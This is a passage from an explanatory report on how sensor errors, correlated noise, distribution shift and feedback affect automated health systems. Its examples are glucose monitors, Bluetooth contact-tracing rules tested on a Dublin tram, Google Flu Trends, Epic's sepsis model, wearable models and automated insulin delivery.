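Here w is a new random error at each five-minute reading, and the coefficients are the medians across sensors. These values imply a correlation of 0.92 between the noise in one reading and the noise in the next (1 would mean they always moved together). The correlation falls to 0.27 for readings half an hour apart and 0.04 for readings an hour apart. With this noise, averaging 12 successive readings reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would.

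The table shows what this does to the false-alarm rate when true glucose is 100 and the alarm level is 70.

| Bias (mg/dL) | Single reading | Mean of 12 independent readings | Mean of 12 readings with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | Practically 0% | 0.04% |
| −15 | 11% | Under 0.001% | 4.6% |
| −35 | 66% | 93% | 71% |

The loss is greatest in the middle row. More than 40% of the false alarms caused by a moderate bias would remain after averaging, whereas a designer who assumed independence would expect none. Correlation weakens the effect of averaging, which makes it less harmful when the bias is large and less useful elsewhere. Individual sensors varied, so these percentages are only a guide.

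The bias of −15 is plausible for this sensor. Vettoretti and colleagues also estimated each sensor's gain and offset, which would be 1 and 0 in a perfect sensor. A quarter of sensors had an initial gain below 0.86, and a quarter had an offset below 2.4 mg/dL. A sensor with those values would initially read about 88 at a true level of 100.

Averaging over a longer period reduces noise but also adds delay. Twelve readings span 55 minutes, and their average reflects the glucose level about 27 minutes ago. If glucose has been falling by 1 mg/dL a minute and is now 65, the average will be about 93, and the alarm will stay silent.

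How long an error lasts partly determines whether averaging removes it. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, report that pressure on a glucose sensor can lower its readings for 15–30 minutes. If the pressure lowers four of 12 readings by 35 mg/dL each, the average of all 12 falls by only about 12 mg/dL. This artefact therefore acts like a large bias in a single reading but more like noise over several hours.

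Correlation between successive errors helps when software calculates a difference. A monitor can estimate how fast glucose is changing by subtracting the previous reading from the current one and dividing by five minutes. If the noise were independent, again with a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL, the estimated rate would have a standard deviation of 3.4 mg/dL a minute, which is too large to be useful. With a correlation of 0.92, it would be about 1.0, because the subtraction removes most of the shared error. A constant bias cancels out. A sensor that estimates the glucose level poorly may therefore still estimate its direction fairly well.

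### Rare conditions

Even a system with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose a contact-tracing system covers 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true contacts, and has a sensitivity of 80%.

| | 5% false positive rate | 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True contacts flagged (of 1,000) | 800 | 800 |
| Other people flagged (of 99,000) | 4,950 | 9,900 |
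| Total flagged | 5,750 | 10,700 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 7.5% |

The general formula, in which p is the share of people who are true cases, is

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)}$$

When p is small, improving the sensitivity raises the predictive value only slightly. Even if the system found all 1,000 contacts, only 16.8% of its alerts would be correct at a 5% false positive rate. The false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.8% for most alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity.

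A small sensor bias can move a system from the first column of the table almost to the second. Suppose the risk scores of contacts and non-contacts follow bell curves of equal width. If a bias raises everyone's score by about a third of a standard deviation, the false positive rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Sensitivity also rises, to 89%, but this does little to offset the extra false positives, and only 8.2% of the people flagged would be true contacts.

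Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does next. It is much harder to justify ordering 10,000 people to stay at home for two weeks than inconveniencing them with an unnecessary home test.

A second check can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct, if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose the system alerts only people whom a second method also flags, and this method also has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among the people already flagged, it would flag 640 of the 800 true contacts and about 248 of the 4,950 others. The positive predictive value would rise from 13.9% to 72%, but the system would miss 36% of true contacts instead of 20%.

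If both methods use Bluetooth, both may wrongly record neighbours on either side of a thin wall as contacts. In the extreme case, the second method flags the same 5,750 people as the first, and the predictive value remains 13.9%. A designer who multiplied the two false positive rates would expect one false alert per 400 non-contacts, but the actual rate would be one in 20.

### Combining sensors

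A system with several sensors can give more weight to the more reliable ones. If the sensors are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most precise weighted average uses weights in inverse proportion to the variances:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Here x_i is the reading from sensor i and σ_i is the standard deviation of its noise. Suppose one glucose sensor has a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL and reads 100, and another has a standard deviation of 6 and reads 90. The formula gives the first a weight of 20% and the second a weight of 80%, for a combined estimate of 92 with a standard deviation of 5.4. A simple average would have a standard deviation of 6.7, which is higher than the better sensor's 6.

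The formula accounts only for noise. If the more precise sensor has a bias of −35 mg/dL, it still gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is on average 28 mg/dL too low. At a true level of 100 and an alarm level of 70, the combined estimate triggers a false alarm about 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the noisier sensor alone.

Blauw and colleagues describe the same trade-off in automated insulin systems. Averaging several sensors reduces large errors but can include a faulty sensor's readings in the estimate. When they wrote, researchers had not agreed on whether such systems needed a second sensor. A second sensor helps because a disagreement between the two reveals a fault, although it does not show which sensor is wrong. Blauw and colleagues suggest that the system then prompt the user for a finger-prick reading. With three sensors, software can take the middle value,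 which one faulty sensor cannot pull far from the other two readings.

Sensors of the same type in the same body also share some of their errors. If n sensors have equal variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. The paired-sensor figures of Biagi and colleagues imply that averaging two sensors reduces the variance by 12%. This is probably too low, because they estimated the shared noise by averaging just two sensors, which leaves half the variance of each sensor's own noise in that estimate. Correcting for this gives a correlation of about 0.5 and a reduction of about 24%, compared with 50% for independent sensors. At that correlation, averaging even 100 sensors would leave about half of the noise variance.

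Adding a different kind of measurement is therefore often more useful than adding another sensor of the same type. For example, sleeping on a glucose sensor can cause errors in its readings, but it doesn't affect a finger-prick test, which has errors of its own.

### From one step to the next

Errors at successive steps can quickly reduce the reliability of a pipeline. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage system that uses language models to find, select and summarise medical studies. If each stage were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole run would be right only 60% of the time:

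$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Lin and Yeh think this substantially overstates the problem. People can correct errors at several points, and the statistical stages use ordinary code, which does not make a language model's mistakes. Many errors also do not cause others. If the system wrongly leaves out a study, for example, the analysis lacks that study, but the omission does not distort how later stages handle the rest. These are sensible reasons to expect accuracy above 60%, but Lin and Yeh have not yet measured it.

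The assumption that errors are independent makes a large difference. With a 5% error rate at each of the ten stages, errors would spoil 50% of runs if no run ever had more than one, but only 5% if they always struck the same runs. Shared causes therefore improve the overall success rate of a chain in which every step has to work.

A backup sensor protects a system less when its failures share a cause with those of the main sensor. The system loses its readings only when both sensors fail. If each fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail together 0.25% of the time. If a flat battery in a shared transmitter causes all of the failures, both will fail together 5% of the time, and the second sensor adds no protection.

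Multiplying the success rates of successive steps gives the correct overall rate if each rate is measured among the cases that got through all the earlier steps. The Leuven calculation came close to this, but it used the share of app users among all contacts rather than among the contacts of infected users. If app users tended to spend time with other app users, that share would have been higher among the contacts of infected users, and the app would have alerted more than 4.3% of exposed contacts.

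Later checks can fix many of the errors made at earlier stages. In the ten-stage example, a check that fixed half of the errors at each stage would raise the overall success rate from 60% to 78%. A single check at the end that fixed 80% of wrong results would raise it to 92% if it never changed a correct result. In practice, checks sometimes change correct results, and no check can recover a Bluetooth contact that the phone never recorded.

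### Does automation compound error?

The claim that automation compounds error combines five premises:

1. Every sensor makes errors.
2. Each step passes on the errors it receives.
3. Each step adds errors of its own.
4. The errors build up instead of cancelling.
5. Nothing corrects the result before the system acts.

If all five premises hold, each additional automated step makes the final decision less reliable. Every sensor makes errors, but good design can make the other four premises at least partly false.

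A step may not pass on every error. Averaging removes some noise, and a threshold blocks errors too small to push a reading across it. For example, if the true glucose level is 140, the average reading is 105 even with a bias of −35, and a single reading will fall below a threshold of 70 only about 0.2% of the time.

Some steps add almost no error. Software that adds up a day's exposure minutes will get the total right unless it has a bug. Staff who copy and add the numbers by hand sometimes make mistakes, so automating this step probably makes the pipeline more reliable.

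Independent errors partly cancel, but a bias that affects several steps in the same direction builds up. Designers who treat all errors as independent will therefore expect too much from averaging and backups. JCGM warns that ignoring dependencies between errors without justification can lead to wrong decisions.

A system's design determines whether anything corrects a sensor error before the system acts on it. Yuan and colleagues cite the Lion Air crash of October 2018, in which a faulty sensor caused an aircraft's anti-stall software to treat normal flight as a stall and automatically make the wrong adjustments. For factories, they propose estimating a failed sensor's value from the remaining sensors, simulating how wrong that estimate might be, and choosing the setting with the smallest worst-case loss. This works only if the other sensors carry information about the missing value. The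 method is also harder to use where the system's actions change its next reading, as in automated insulin delivery, or where conditions differ from those the designers planned for.

Automation can also repeat the same error on a large scale, even if no step enlarges it. A contact tracer who misjudges distances affects only the cases she handles, and another tracer may err in the opposite direction. When the NHS COVID-19 app ran at the wrong sensitivity, the mistake affected users across England and Wales in the same way, so it could not average out, though a single software update could correct it for everyone.

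## Brittle inference

Designers can calculate how an error will affect a decision only if they know how a reading relates to what they want to infer. That relationship can change once a system is in use. The system may then make many more mistakes even though its outputs look the same.

### What makes an inference brittle

An inference is brittle if its output changes greatly, without warning, when conditions depart modestly from those its designers assumed. Four imaginary contact-tracing apps show how this differs from other faults:

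- An app that finds 60% of close contacts everywhere is inaccurate, but a health department can plan for the 40% it misses.
- An app that puts the chance of a close contact at "50–90%" is uncertain, and its users can see that.
- An app that overestimates every distance by 20% is biased, and its designers can correct it by dividing by 1.2.
- An app that finds 90% of close contacts outdoors but 20% on trams, and sends the same alerts in both places, is brittle.

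The brittle app could easily pass its tests. If nine in ten test contacts took place outdoors, it would find 83% of all the test contacts, and its failure on trams would be hard to notice.

An error near a cut-off affects only people whose readings are close to it, but when a brittle system fails, its error rate changes for a whole setting or group of people.

The usual trigger is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Some shifts are fairly easy to handle. If an infection becomes rarer, a smaller share of alerts will be correct, but a health authority can calculate the new share. Shifts that change what a reading means do more damage. A signal strength that indicated 1 metre in a park may indicate 4 metres in a metal carriage, and the system cannot distinguish the two cases from the reading alone.

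The same shift may ruin one system and barely affect another. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) uses the term robustness for reliable performance under conditions such as noise or missing data. In one example, software recognises physical activity from two motion sensors. If one switches off to save power, accuracy can fall drastically unless the designers prepared the software for the loss.

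Whether a change counts as modest depends on what the system is for. A contact-tracing app is brittle if it fails on trams, but not if it fails underwater, because tracing contact between strangers was a main reason to build the apps.

### The tram experiment

Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, tested the Google and Apple service on a commuter tram in Dublin. They gave seven volunteers identical Google Pixel 2 phones and seated them from under 1 metre to about 5 metres apart. The volunteers used their phones as commuters would during three 15-minute tests, and swapped seats between tests. In the last test, two put their phones in their trouser pockets. The tests produced data on 108 pairs of phone positions, about half less than 2 metres apart.

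The service measures attenuation, the loss of signal strength between two phones, in decibels (dB). On the tram, attenuation had little relation to distance. Leith and Farrell also moved two phones apart along the aisle. Attenuation rose until the phones were 1.5 metres apart, levelled off, jumped at 3 metres and then fell as the distance increased further. The tram's metal walls, floor and ceiling probably caused this by reflecting radio waves.

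The way people held their phones also mattered. When different volunteers sat in the same seats, attenuation often rose or fell by as much as 10 dB. In open space, tripling the distance adds roughly 10 dB of attenuation, so a different grip could affect the signal as much as moving from 1 metre away to 3.

Health authorities turned these measurements into alerts with simple rules. The Swiss app calculated

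$$\text{score} = B_1 + 0.5\,B_2$$

where B₁ is the number of minutes with attenuation below 50 dB and B₂ is the number of minutes between 50 and 55 dB. It sent an alert if the score exceeded 15.

Suppose two people sit together for 16 minutes with a steady attenuation of 49 dB. The score is 16, and the app sends an alert. If they sit just as close for just as long, but one of them holds the phone differently and attenuation rises to 59 dB, the score is zero because the rule doesn't count minutes above 55 dB.

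The German app used the same formula with limits of 55 and 63 dB and sent an alert if the score exceeded 10. The Italian app counted every minute below 73 dB in full and required more than 15 minutes to send an alert. The table shows how each rule treats the 16-minute contact.

| Attenuation | Swiss score | German score | Italian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 dB | 16 (alert) | 16 (alert) | 16 (alert) |
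| 59 dB | 0 (no alert) | 8 (no alert) | 16 (alert) |
| 69 dB | 0 (no alert) | 0 (no alert) | 16 (alert) |

The Italian rule counts almost any signal the phone can detect. A Pixel 2 stops receiving other phones' codes reliably at about 75 dB. The change in grip therefore has little effect on the rule's results, but the rule also hardly distinguishes near phones from distant ones.

On the tram data, the Swiss rule produced no alerts. The Italian rule flagged about half of the pairs within 2 metres and about half of the pairs further apart, so an alert gave no information about who had been close. The German rule, with the app's actual threshold of 10, flagged 9% of near pairs and 9% of far pairs. Leith and Farrell state in their abstract that the German rule triggered no alerts, but in their detailed results this holds only if the score has to exceed 15.

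Adjusting the settings would not have solved the problem. Leith and Farrell tried a range of signal limits and durations, and every setting that caught more of the near pairs also flagged more of the far ones, at almost the same rate. They compare the rules' performance to choosing passengers at random.

The experiment was small, and its 108 pairs came from seven people in the same few seats, so they amount to far fewer than 108 independent tests. Everyone used the same phone model. Taken alone, the results show only that the rules were inaccurate on one tram. The evidence that the rules are brittle comes from comparing these results with the mannequin tests at Lincoln Laboratory, where signal loss tracked distance fairly well as long as no body was in the way.

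The length of the tests may also have made alerts less likely under the Swiss rule. Each test lasted 15 minutes, and the rule requires a score above 15, so even a perfect signal could trigger an alert only if the phone overcounted the minutes. Phones sometimes overcount. Leith and Farrell, in *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence* (2021), found that the service might report 20 minutes for two phones that had spent 15 minutes together, because it listens for other phones only about every four minutes.

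Short gaps between contacts made the overcounting worse. In one set of tests, two phones spent five minutes together, some time apart and then another five minutes together. With a five-minute gap, the service reported 19 minutes of contact. With a 15-minute gap, it reported the correct total of 10. If attenuation stayed below 50 dB, the Swiss rule would trigger an alert in the first case but not in the second.

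Software updates could change the readings too. The service calculates attenuation as

$$\text{attenuation} = \text{transmit power} - (\text{received strength} + \text{correction})$$

For the Pixel 2, Google changed the transmit power in this formula from −16 to −31 dB and the correction from −4 to −6 dB, to compensate for differences between phone models. Two phones 1 metre apart, with a received strength of −82 dB, would have had an attenuation of 70 dB before these changes and 57 dB after them. Under the German rule, the score for a 30-minute contact at that distance would have risen from 0 to 15, enough for an alert.

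Google recalibrated the service in June 2020, after Switzerland and Italy had already launched their apps. The new values may well have been more accurate, but Google installed its updates silently and published almost nothing about what they changed. A health authority that had tested its rule in May therefore could not assume that the results still applied in July.

### Why exposure apps still prevented infections

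Evidence from everyday use is more favourable to the apps. Geenen and colleagues cite an estimate that the UK's app reduced cases. Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023) report in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* that people who received an alert from that app were 2 to 20 times more likely to later report a positive test. Although several of these researchers worked on exposure apps, they conclude that the technology fell short of its promise in most places.

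These findings are compatible with the tram results, partly because Leith and Farrell tested whether a rule could identify people within 2 metres, while the field studies measured infections. The virus can travel further than 2 metres through shared air, so a passenger 4 metres away may have caught it, even though an alert to that passenger counts as a mistake in the tram experiment. Masel and colleagues point out that distance predicts infection only moderately well.

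An alert also shows that someone spent time within Bluetooth range of an infected person, which raises their risk even if the app cannot estimate the distance between them. Suppose 1% of the population will test positive in the next two weeks, compared with 5% of people who shared a tram with an infected passenger. An app that picked passengers from that tram at random would still alert people with five times the average risk.

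Long contacts are easier to detect than short ones, such as those on a tram ride. If two colleagues share an office for eight hours and attenuation is below 50 dB for only 5% of that time, the Swiss score is 24, well above the threshold. Long contacts are also more likely to spread the virus, so a rule that fails on a 15-minute tram ride may still find many of the contacts that matter most.

The field results are less reassuring about exposures between strangers. Colleagues and relatives often hear about an infection directly, so they may learn nothing new from an alert. Masel and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from alerting people who would not otherwise learn of their exposure in time, which on public transport is nearly everyone. An app can therefore perform well on average but fail on public transport, where its alerts would be most useful.

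Masel and colleagues think developers spent too much effort tuning Bluetooth to a distance of 2 metres. They would have preferred an app that recorded the details of each exposure and whether an infection followed, so that health authorities could base the rules on actual infections. The data would also reveal changes, such as a new variant that made people infectious earlier. The original settings relied on early studies of when people were infectious, and health authorities did not update those settings for new variants.

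### Google Flu Trends

The tram rules failed when people took their phones somewhere new. A system can also fail in its original location if the behaviour it measures changes. Google Flu Trends, which Google published from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known example in public health.

Google Flu Trends relied on a stable relationship between flu-related searches and illness. Suppose 100 searches per 100,000 people usually corresponded to flu-like illness in 2% of doctor visits. If Google then starts suggesting flu-related searches to people with a cough, and the rate rises to 150, a model that scales in proportion to searches will estimate 3%, even though no more people are ill.

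The count of 150 is correct, but its meaning has shifted. The system would have received the same count in a real outbreak, so a check for missing or impossible values would find nothing wrong.

The long run of overestimates that Biemer reports fits this explanation, because a lasting change in search behaviour would push the estimates in one direction. The overestimates do not prove the explanation, because news coverage of flu could also lead healthy people to search, and several causes may have worked together.

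The change in search behaviour biased the model's estimates, but a steady bias is fairly easy to correct. Analysts can compare the search data with doctors' reports of flu, which arrive later, and adjust the model. The inference was still brittle because the bias came from a change to Google's search suggestions. An adjustment based on last winter's searches would be wrong if Google changed its suggestions again.

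### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had a similar problem with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Epic, a US company that makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 using data such as vital signs and laboratory results, and updates the score every 15 minutes.

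Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

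Epic and the 2021 study counted different patients as true sepsis cases, so the gap between their results does not prove that the model was brittle. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

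Later work from the same university found a more serious weakness. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. One of its inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, so the score rises after a doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes them. In old hospital records this looks like successful prediction, but a doctor who has already started treatment does not need the warning.

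The first model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. Some of this spread is probably because the evaluations defined sepsis and scored the model differently.

#### When COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic caused a sudden distribution shift in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the sepsis model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched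 the alerts off in April 2020.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but to 14% at most, even if all 953 original alerts remained and only patients without an alert had left the count. The rest of the rise must have come from new alerts.

Wong and colleagues did not check how many of those new alerts were correct. Many COVID-19 patients became dangerously ill, so a high score may have been reasonable. Even a correct alert can cause problems if it leads staff to follow a treatment plan for bacterial sepsis when the patient has a virus.

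#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each health system can train it on its own patients' records. The largest comparison of the two versions is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), in which both were run on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site.

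It also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis), the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The same score still meant different things at different hospitals. The table shows the cut-off each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and what would happen if it used that cut-off.

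| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and the scores on the screen would have looked normal. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, which should have lowered MetroHealth's share of correct alerts. That share was higher than Michigan's because the model wrongly flagged far fewer patients at MetroHealth, so the rarity of sepsis does not explain Michigan's many false alarms.

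Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on people who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it in hospital. Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients, who tend to develop sepsis later. A hospital might overlook such a modest difference in patients when it buys a model that worked well elsewhere.

A missing blood test can also make the scores unreliable. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score during a patient's first hour if they do not yet have a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet, so the model had no usable score for them. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of their accuracy figures. Withholding a score is safer than showing a misleading one, but only if staff know that a missing score does not mean the patient is well.

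The other large evaluation took place at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits without showing doctors the scores, so they could not influence treatment. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The model and the patients were the same each time, which is a reason to be careful when comparing AUCs from separate studies.

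The mix of patients had a larger effect. Under the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them are fairly easy to score lower than someone with sepsis. A hospital that used the model only on its wards should therefore not expect an AUC of 0.89.

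Dutta and colleagues also report some evidence of stability. They trained the model on records from early 2023, tested it from March to August 2024, and detected no decline in accuracy over those months. However, nothing as disruptive as the arrival of COVID-19 happened during the test, so the test does not show how the new version would respond to another pandemic.

### Adding noise to wearable data

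Researchers can test whether a model is brittle without waiting for a pandemic by training it on clean data and adding errors only to the test data. This simulates a hospital buying the model and connecting it to a worse sensor.

In *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors*, Que, Breschi and Wang (2026) tried to estimate the movement of the whole body from a sensor on the wrist. They used motion data from ten healthy volunteers, who walked in various ways and stood up from a chair. One model used only equations for how the parts of the arm move together. Others used neural networks, either alone or combined with the equations.

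On clean data, the equations had typical errors of 6.7–12.5% for walking, and the best combined models had errors of 5.3–9.3%. The difference became much larger when the team added Gaussian noise, which puts a random error on every reading. At the highest noise levels, the equations did worse than guessing the average movement every time.

The result was quite different for "salt-and-pepper" noise, which leaves most readings unchanged but turns a few into extreme values. This noise had little effect on the equations but affected some of the neural networks more, especially those that treated each moment separately and could not use the readings before and after an extreme value to recognise it as a fault.

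A model can therefore be robust to one kind of noise but brittle under another. Real sensors produce both, since electronic noise affects every reading and a loose strap causes occasional jumps. A manufacturer that tested models against only one kind could easily choose the wrong model.

Que and colleagues also found that errors could spread. One design, in which a neural network refined a first estimate from the equations, did badly under Gaussian noise, probably because the estimate was already wrong when it reached the network. Another design's performance hardly changed as the noise increased, but it was among the least accurate on clean data, so its stability was of little use, as with the Italian app's rule.

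The study's ten healthy participants cannot represent patients with an unusual walk, and its artificial noise is simpler than real sensor errors, so the models might rank differently on a hospital ward. The method is still useful because it shows where a model starts to fail before anyone relies on it.

#### Language models as forecasters

Some researchers use general-purpose language models to forecast sensor data. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) describes the basic method, which is to write past readings as text and have the model continue the sequence. The model could match or beat methods designed for forecasting, without being trained on the data it was forecasting.

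Small errors could break such a forecast, because even a tiny change in a reading changes the digits in the text, and a language model may continue the new text quite differently. However, *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) reports that deliberately adding noise to the past readings improved forecasts at most noise levels in tests of nine language models. Several models did best with very little noise.

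However, the models differed greatly in their sensitivity to noise, with some giving steady results as it increased while the accuracy of others fluctuated. The test used a standard forecasting dataset from outside health care and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The researchers could choose the amount of noise that worked best, whereas a hospital has to accept whatever errors its sensors make. The results are a good reason not to assume every small error is harmful, but they do not show that a language model could safely forecast a patient's glucose.

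### Does broader training make models less brittle?

If models fail under conditions that their designers left out, an obvious remedy is to train them on more conditions, including more kinds of people, devices and gaps in the data. They should then encounter fewer unfamiliar conditions in use.

The strongest evidence for this in wearable data comes from Google's *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model called SensorFM on records from five million people. The records are full of gaps because people take their watches off or run out of battery. The team hid further parts of the incomplete records and trained the model to fill in what was missing, instead of discarding those records.

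This prepared the model well for missing data. When the team removed 60 consecutive minutes from a day's record, SensorFM's estimate of the daily step count was still 99.7% accurate. An hour is about 4% of a day, so software that ignored the gap would often be nearly right too. Its errors would always be undercounts, though, and could be large if the missing hour contained the day's only walk.

SensorFM's output also predicted 34 of 35 health measures and personal characteristics more accurately than models built on hand-picked features. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased both model size and the amount of training data. Because SensorFM did better on so many tasks, it has probably learned something general about how bodies behave rather than the quirks of a single study.

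But all of those tests used Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices, and Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not work on other brands without further adaptation. Although the five million people differ widely in their bodies and habits, they wore few kinds of sensor, and a change of sensor is one of the most likely shifts in practice.

In *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) support large models for wearable data but warn that differences in device design, calibration and position on the body may have a larger effect as models grow. Previous demonstrations that larger models do better mostly used similar devices worn in the same place. They argue for a research programme and do not measure the effect of these differences.

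Epic's second sepsis model improved in a different way, because each hospital trained it on its own patients. Local training fits a model closely to the conditions where it will be used, but it may also make the model harder to use at other hospitals. The evaluations don't show how much local training helped, because Epic changed the type of model at the same time. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had also used local training, so there was no version without it for comparison.

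Broader training is most useful for conditions that designers can foresee and collect data on, such as a missing hour or an unfamiliar watch. Google could not have trained its flu model in 2008 on the effects of search suggestions it had not yet introduced. Designers could add such changes to the training data only after the first failure.

More data also cannot supply information that a sensor never recorded. A model trained on thousands of tram journeys might learn to ignore signal strength on trams, which would at least prevent false confidence. Identifying who sat close together would require a different measurement, such as ultrasound, which Masel and colleagues expect to measure distance more precisely than Bluetooth.

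## Feedback in automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system is a closed loop because each dose changes the glucose level that the sensor measures next. A contact-tracing alert, by contrast, doesn't affect the next Bluetooth signal a phone receives. Feedback in the insulin system corrects many mistakes, but it can also take someone's glucose to a dangerous level while the readings look normal.

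Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose within an hour or two, while too little lets glucose rise, usually more slowly. With almost no insulin, the body burns fat so fast that acids build up in the blood, a life-threatening condition called ketoacidosis.

### How the loop works

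An automated system consists of a glucose sensor, a control program and an insulin pump. It repeats five steps:

1. **Estimate:** The sensor sends a reading every few minutes, and the software estimates current glucose.
2. **Forecast:** The software predicts where glucose is heading from the recent trend, the insulin already given and any meal the user has entered.
3. **Dose:** The pump increases, reduces or stops the flow of insulin under the skin.
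4. **Delayed effect:** The insulin slowly enters the blood and lowers glucose.
5. **Next estimate:** The new reading reflects part of that effect, along with food, exercise and sensor error.

The delay between an insulin dose and its effect makes control difficult. Blauw and colleagues say that rapid-acting insulin has its greatest effect about 90 minutes after the dose and some effect for up to eight hours. They recommend that the software set a new dose about every 15 minutes, which means it makes several more decisions before the first dose has its greatest effect.

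Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The correct dose is 80/50 = 1.6 units. Fifteen minutes later only 0.1 units have acted, and glucose is 195. Software that looked only at the new reading would give another 1.5 units, and the total of 3.1 units would eventually take glucose down to 45. To prevent this, the software subtracts the insulin that has not yet acted, known as insulin on board:

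$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{target}}{50} - \text{insulin on board}$$

At 195 this gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the pump waits.

Feedback is good at correcting dosing errors. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by only 40, the first 1.6 units bring it to 136 instead of 120. The sensor detects the difference, and a further 0.32 units bring it to about 123. The software can make this correction without the true figure of 40, although it would reach 120 faster with it.

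### What users still decide

Automated insulin delivery systems differ in how much they do without the user. Blauw and colleagues distinguish several levels of automation, starting with pumps that can only reduce or stop insulin.

| Type of system | What the software does alone | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose suspend | Reduces or stops insulin when glucose is low or approaching a low level | Sets all other doses |
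| Control to range | Also increases insulin when glucose is high or approaching a high level | Sets background rates and gives meal doses |
| Hybrid closed loop | Continuously adjusts insulin towards a target | Tells the system about meals |
| Fully closed loop | Does the same without meal information | Maintains the equipment |

When Blauw and colleagues wrote in 2016, regulators had approved only the first type. *Tips for successful use of commercial automated insulin delivery systems* (Di Molfetta, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that hybrid systems have since become standard treatment for type 1 diabetes in high-income countries. It describes the five systems most common in Italy, all of which adjust insulin without needing the user's approval. Users still have to start meal doses, plan for exercise, respond to alerts, and treat low or very high glucose.

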